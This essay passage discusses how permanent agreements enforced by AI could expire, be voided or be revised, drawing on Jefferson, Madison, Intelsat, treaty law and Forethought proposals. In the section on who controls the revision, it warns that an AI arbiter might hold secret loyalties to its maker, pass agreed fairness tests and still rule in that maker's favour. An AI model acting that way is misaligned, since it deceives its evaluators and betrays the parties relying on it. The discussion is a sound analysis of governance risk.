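In September 1789, a month after French nobles renounced their feudal privileges, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that one generation has no right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not pass it on loaded with debts. He compared two generations to two independent nations because no court has authority over both.

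Jefferson used a mortality table by the naturalist Buffon to work out how long laws should last. He calculated that half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be dead by then, so he concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after 19 years. With modern lifespans, the same method would give a limit of well over thirty years, and if medicine stopped people from ageing, it might give no limit at all.

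Jefferson argued that a new generation can't easily repeal the laws it dislikes, because representation is unequal, factions take over councils and bribery corrupts them. A law that expires automatically doesn't need a majority to end it. His argument is even stronger for a perfectly enforced treaty, because the downstream state can't repeal the 80/20 split without the consent of the state that benefits from it.

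He applied the principle to feudal dues too. If the dead could not bind the living, the lords had no right to compensation, and paying them would be an act of generosity. The National Assembly disagreed, as its buyout scheme showed.

*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written the following February, replied that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. A country that borrows to repel an invader also protects people not yet born, so it can fairly ask them to help pay. Madison would let obligations pass down as long as they did not exceed what the earlier generation had provided. In the river case, people who drink from a reservoir that the treaty made possible would owe something in return, but perhaps not 80% of the water forever.

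Madison also foresaw practical problems if all laws expired together. Most property rights would disappear too, and people would fight over whether to restore the old arrangement. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. The uncertainty would favour shrewd and enterprising people over everyone else. Today, it might favour whoever had the best AI delegate.

Madison's alternative was tacit assent, in which people who do not object to an established law can be taken to accept it. This is a weak basis for perfect enforcement. Silence is little evidence of consent when objecting would change nothing, and someone born in the downstream state forty years after the signing has no way to refuse. But Madison also said he would be glad to see Americans adopt Jefferson's idea as a check on a generation tempted to burden its successors.

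### What happens when an agreement expires

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, revives Jefferson's proposal for a time when AI could make commitments permanent. Major new laws and institutions would lapse after, for example, 20 years unless people reauthorised them. The limit could also be a set amount of computation, because a calendar deadline might come far too late if AI systems did 20 years' worth of thinking in two. MacAskill thinks temporary terms are most useful where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space.

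One of his precedents is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had a large technical lead in the early 1960s and wanted an agreement quickly. Its allies accepted interim terms that gave the United States about 60% of the votes, in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller.

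The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) set a target of 1 January 1970 for the permanent terms, but kept the interim terms in force until permanent ones replaced them. This gave the United States a reason to delay, and it tried to prolong the interim period. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

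The United States gave up its majority even though it benefited from delay. It wanted its allies' cooperation, and any member could leave the interim agreement on three months' notice. If an enforcer had stopped members from leaving and applied the interim terms until the United States accepted new ones, the United States might have kept its majority for much longer.

The rule for what happens if renewal talks fail can therefore matter more than the expiry date. Suppose the river treaty comes up for renewal after thirty years. The table shows the likely result in two cases. In the first, the downstream state could win 35 units in a fight and the upstream state could win 45. In the second, the upstream state could take 90.

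| If the talks fail | Downstream state has grown stronger | Upstream state has grown stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The old terms continue | 80/20 | 80/20 |
| The treaty lapses | 55/45 | 90/10 |
| An agreed fallback of 60/40 applies | 60/40 | 60/40 |

If the old terms continue after the expiry date, expiry does almost nothing for the downstream state. If the treaty lapses, the new split depends on each side's strength that year, so Forethought worries that parties would race to arm themselves before the talks. A fixed fallback removes the reason to race, provided the enforcer can still control the gates. But the parties have to choose the fallback when they sign, and the stronger side will want one close to the original terms.

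Forethought also suggests reaching agreements in stages. Two powers could divide only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years and promise to negotiate the rest later. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. Since 1991 any of the treaty's leading members has been able to demand a review conference, but none has. The treaty continues without one, so its members could leave the question open without risking the whole arrangement.

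Expiry is more dangerous when the agreement protects the weaker side. The strongest part of the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress made this requirement temporary and renewed it four times, most recently in 2006 for 25 years. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places it covered, because the formula relied on decades-old data. Black voters could lose this protection if a single renewal or court case went against them. Protections like these should probably continue unless the protected group agrees to change them.

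### Coercion at the signing

The philosopher David Gauthier tells a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides gain at first, since the masters no longer pay for guards and the slaves no longer suffer beatings. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep working.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, concludes that fair bargaining has to start from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off, a condition he calls the proviso. Without it, he argues, cooperation tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, historical accident or unequal technology. Automated enforcement could be such a technology. It would keep the former slaves in his example at work, so the bargain would no longer fail by itself.

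Gauthier also argues that people should refuse in the first place any deal that gives them less than a fair share, a policy he calls narrow compliance. As Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, people who accept any deal that leaves them slightly better off invite others to demand nearly all the gains. If everyone refused to take less than a fair share, nobody would profit from demanding more.

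The legal scholars Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman pointed out that someone who is alone in refusing unfair deals gives up useful ones without changing how anyone else behaves. In one of Koons's examples, two people get 2 each if both refuse unfair deals and 1 each if both accept them. If only one refuses, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and get 1 each.

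Koons's solution is to refuse to deal with people who accept unfair terms, as well as with people who demand them. In his revised example, both get 3 if both refuse, and anyone who then starts accepting unfair deals drops to 1. Refusing is now stable, but so is accepting, because someone who refuses alone still gets 0. People would have to switch together, after first agreeing on what counts as fair. AI delegates might make such a boycott practical by checking each other's past deals. But the boycott would be cruel to a poor country that had signed a bad treaty because it needed the water.

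The law can sometimes release a party from an agreement it has signed. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. The article does not mention economic pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls the line between the threat of violence and the threat of extreme poverty a fine one. A rule against threats would release a minister who signed with foreign troops on the border, but not the farmer in Krier's example who sold his pollution rights because he needed cash.

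Forethought proposes a broader power to release people from bad deals. The parties could agree in advance that their deal will be void if a particular AI model, perhaps one that does not exist yet, later judges that it was poorly conceived. The model would have to distinguish mistakes that were recognisable at the time from regret at losing a gamble. Forethought admits that people who sign rashly are unlikely to ask for such a clause, and suggests that some deals could be required to include one. The clause would not help a coerced state either, because the side making the threats would not offer it and no government above both states could impose it.

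The arbiter would also have to decide what should replace a void treaty. Suppose the upstream state seized the headwaters ten years before the signing, and that before the seizure each state could get 40 units without an agreement. If the gains from cooperation are divided equally, starting from 40 each gives a 50/50 split, while starting from the 70 and 10 that followed the seizure gives the existing 80/20 split. Declaring the treaty void without undoing the seizure could therefore lead the two states back to the same terms.

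The arbiter must also make few mistakes. If it wrongly voided 1% of sound treaties each year, about a quarter of them would be gone within thirty years, and a state that feared attack could not rely on a treaty for protection. Two limits would help: the arbiter could consider only evidence about the signing, and it could hold only one hearing unless someone later found important new documents. A state could then escape a treaty by showing that it had signed under threat, but not merely by becoming stronger.

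### Changed circumstances

In the 1560s a French engineer, Adam de Craponne, agreed to supply farmers in Provence with water from an irrigation canal for a fixed fee. Three centuries later the fee no longer covered the canal's upkeep, and a court in Aix raised it. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 1876. It held that judges could not alter an agreement because of time and circumstances, however fair the change might seem to them.

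Until a reform took effect in October 2016, French courts would not revise private contracts because circumstances had changed. Under Article 1195 of the civil code, a party can now ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change has made its side of the contract excessively costly and it had not accepted that risk. That party must keep performing the contract during the talks. If the talks fail, a judge can eventually revise the contract or end it.

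German courts revised contracts after the hyperinflation of 1923 let borrowers repay mortgages in worthless money. Under section 313 of the German civil code, in force since 2002, a court can adapt a contract if the parties would not have signed on the same terms had they foreseen a later change in circumstances, and if it would be unreasonable to hold one of them to the original terms.

States have much narrower grounds for leaving an agreement. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change has radically transformed what the state still has to do. A state cannot use the article if the treaty fixes a border or if the state caused the change by breaking its own obligations.

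Hungary tried to rely on this rule in a dispute over a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 and ended the treaty in 1992, citing the fall of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. It noted that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses that would have let the two countries take it into account.

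Rules of this kind would seldom help the downstream state. They apply when an agreement has become much more burdensome or has lost its basis. A better army doesn't make receiving 20 units a year more burdensome, though a drought or a tripling of the state's population might qualify. The law on changed circumstances therefore offers relief from bad luck but doesn't let a party use new bargaining power to get better terms. That limit may be right, since a rule that rewarded military strength would encourage states to acquire it.

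Parties to an automated agreement could list the conditions that would reopen it. The river treaty might reopen if the flow stayed below 80 units for five years, or if one state's population grew to twice the other's. Software can apply such conditions with little effort, although either side might tamper with the measurements. But a list leaves out whatever its drafters didn't foresee, including the worst surprises. A broad clause about "fundamental change" would cover these, but a judge would need discretion to apply it, which would make outcomes harder to predict.

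Better forecasting could also weaken these rules. If AI delegates consider thousands of possible futures before signing, an arbiter might decide that the parties foresaw almost everything and accepted the risk. The French rule has a related gap, because a party can agree to bear the risk of unforeseen changes. A company with more bargaining power can put that term in its standard contract.

### Unfairness that builds up

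Sometimes no single agreement is to blame for unfair terms. Rawls argued in "The Basic Structure as Subject", an essay from the late 1970s, that many apparently fair deals can together produce a distribution in which people no longer bargain freely. Imagine a valley where a hundred families own equal shares of the water. Each year a few families have a bad harvest and sell their shares at a fair price. After fifty years, ten families own most of the water and everyone else has to buy from them. Nobody cheated, but a newcomer has very little choice about the terms for buying water.

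Rawls wanted taxes, inheritance laws and public education to keep correcting the overall distribution, rather than have courts reopen the sales. No family could have predicted how its sale would combine with all the others, and people need simple rules they can rely on. With society's main institutions doing this, people could make binding contracts without worrying about their effects on society as a whole.

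Taxing the gains from permanent agreements is an attractive solution because it leaves the agreements alone. If a tax took half of whatever either side received above 60 units and gave it to the other, an 80/20 treaty would leave the parties with 70 and 30. The gates would keep working as the parties had programmed them, and voters could change the tax later without anyone breaking a promise.

Taxation cannot correct the effects of an unfair agreement if the agreement also controls the tax. Stabilisation clauses in oil and mining contracts can provide this control. Enforcing a contract with such a clause would protect it from the institutions meant to correct its effects. The remedy would be a rule that no private contract can limit future taxation, and a government would need to adopt it before signing any contract with such a limit.

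Rawls was also writing about a single society with a government. No authority can tax two states that share a river, so they would have to create one by treaty. The upstream state would then bargain over the tax as well as the water, and it could demand a larger allotment to offset the tax it expected to pay.

### Limits on what people can sign away

In the early 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of its state-owned companies. Forethought recounts that most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A few insiders became enormously rich. Few sellers could have proved duress or fraud, and many had no realistic way to earn back what they had lost.

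Forethought suggests that society might let people commit no more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, at least in the early years. Even someone who made a terrible deal would then keep 90%. No judge would have to decide what each party had understood, and the cap would protect people who would never think to ask for a voiding clause. Forethought also considers limiting the share of resources anyone can own and requiring people to pass a test of understanding before they sign.

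A cap blocks good deals along with bad ones, but the loss may be smaller than one would expect. The two great powers at even odds would each get 5,000 units from an equal split, but each values the contest at only 100. If they could promise only 10%, the winner would end up with 9,000 units and the loser with 1,001. With the same logarithmic values, that arrangement is worth a guaranteed 3,000 units to each, because the loser's first thousand units matter far more than the winner's last thousand. The loser would still face a rival nine times its size and depend on the enforcer to keep protecting its share.

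Caps can also protect people who had no part in the negotiations. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divided the river between two groups of American states "in perpetuity", with 7.5 million acre-feet a year for each. The negotiators relied on records from unusually wet years. Since 2000 the river's average natural flow has been a little over 12 million acre-feet, below the 15 million they allotted. The negotiators also left out the Native American tribes along the river, and Mexico got a guaranteed amount only in 1944. The states have since shared shortages under temporary rules instead of rewriting the compact.

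A treaty that divided the flow by percentage would have avoided much of the trouble the error caused. To protect outsiders, the compact could have kept back part of the water, say a tenth, for unsettled claims. It could instead have let outsiders demand a review, but this becomes unworkable if too many can do it. Each fishing village in the delta could threaten to hold up the treaty unless the two states paid it. A reserve avoids that threat, although somebody still has to decide which outsiders get the water.

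### The price of a reopening clause

The weaker side will usually have to give something up at the signing to get a right to better terms later. Suppose the river treaty covers two equal periods, and both states value the two periods equally and care only about how much water they get on average. The downstream state gets 20 units in each period. A review before the second period would set its share at 35 or 5 units, with equal probability, depending on which state had grown stronger.

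A review that can raise or lower the downstream state's share leaves its average at 20 units, so neither side has to compensate the other for it. If the review could only raise the share, the downstream state would get either 35 or 20 units in the second period, an average of 27.5. The upstream state would lose 7.5 units on average, and to break even it would have to cut the downstream state's share in the first period from 20 to 12.5. The downstream state's expected total would then be 12.5 + 27.5 = 40, the same as without the clause.

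The price depends on how likely the upstream state thinks the downstream state is to grow strong. If it puts the chance at 10%, it would lose only 1.5 units on average from the clause, so it should be willing to sell for slightly more than that. A downstream state that privately expects to grow strong could therefore buy the clause cheaply, but only before the upstream state notices. Better forecasting by the upstream state would raise the price.

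A poor state may not want the clause even on fair terms. With log utility, the downstream state would give up at most 4.9 units in the first period for the upward-only review, but the upstream state needs at least 7.5. The clause takes water from the downstream state when it is short and returns most of it in a future where it has 35 units. The two-way review requires no water in exchange, but it is no better for the downstream state, which values an even chance of 35 or 5 units the same as a certain 13.2. So the absence of a reopening clause doesn't prove that the stronger side refused one, because the weaker side may have decided that it needed the water now.

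That decision would bind people who had no part in it. The generation that signs would make concessions to get the clause and a later generation would benefit, so a government facing an election has little reason to seek one. A clause tied to need would be easier to justify. If the downstream state got extra water only after its own rains failed, the clause would deliver water when each unit was most valuable, and even a cautious government might think that worth the concessions.

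### Who controls the revision

Once the weaker side has secured the right to a review, it needs to be able to start one. Intelsat's interim agreement handled this well by requiring the United States to call the conference on permanent terms. The UK Foreign Office text required a report by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The report also had to represent "all shades of opinion", which mattered because the United States had most of the votes on the committee that wrote it. The conference opened on time, in February 1969. An automated agreement could start the review itself, so that neither government would have to convene it.

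Whoever chooses the judge has even more influence. If the parties name an AI model when they sign, both can examine it, but it will be badly out of date in thirty years. If they agree to use the best model available at the time of the review, the stronger side may have built it. Forethought suggests requiring the model to pass agreed tests of fairness, openness and rigour. But MacAskill, discussing how AI could help someone seize power, warns that AI systems could have undetectable secret loyalties. A model secretly loyal to its maker could pass every test and still rule in its maker's favour in the actual review.

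The stronger side could also influence an honest arbiter. Its delegates could prepare better arguments, supply most of the data, or submit more evidence shortly before a deadline than the other side could examine. It might offer the downstream state's leaders a private benefit to let the date pass without a claim. Jefferson's complaint about factions and bribery applies to reviews as much as to repeal.

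Somebody then has to change the instructions the gates follow. As with an upgradeable smart contract, anyone who can replace the rules can rewrite the whole agreement. If both governments have to approve the change, the upstream state can veto any ruling it dislikes, so the review is only advisory. If the arbiter can make the change alone, whoever controls the arbiter also controls the river. Forethought notes that capturing a strong enough enforcer has always threatened to become "the highest-stakes game in town", though it hopes that a jointly designed AI enforcer could be tamper-proof.

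The parties could limit the damage by letting the arbiter make only small changes alone and requiring both governments to approve larger ones. If the arbiter could move no more than 5 units per review, a captured arbiter could not take much before the other side noticed and objected. But the limit would also slow honest corrections. At one review every ten years, it would take fifty years to get from 80/20 to the 55/45 split that the downstream state could have won by threatening to walk out.
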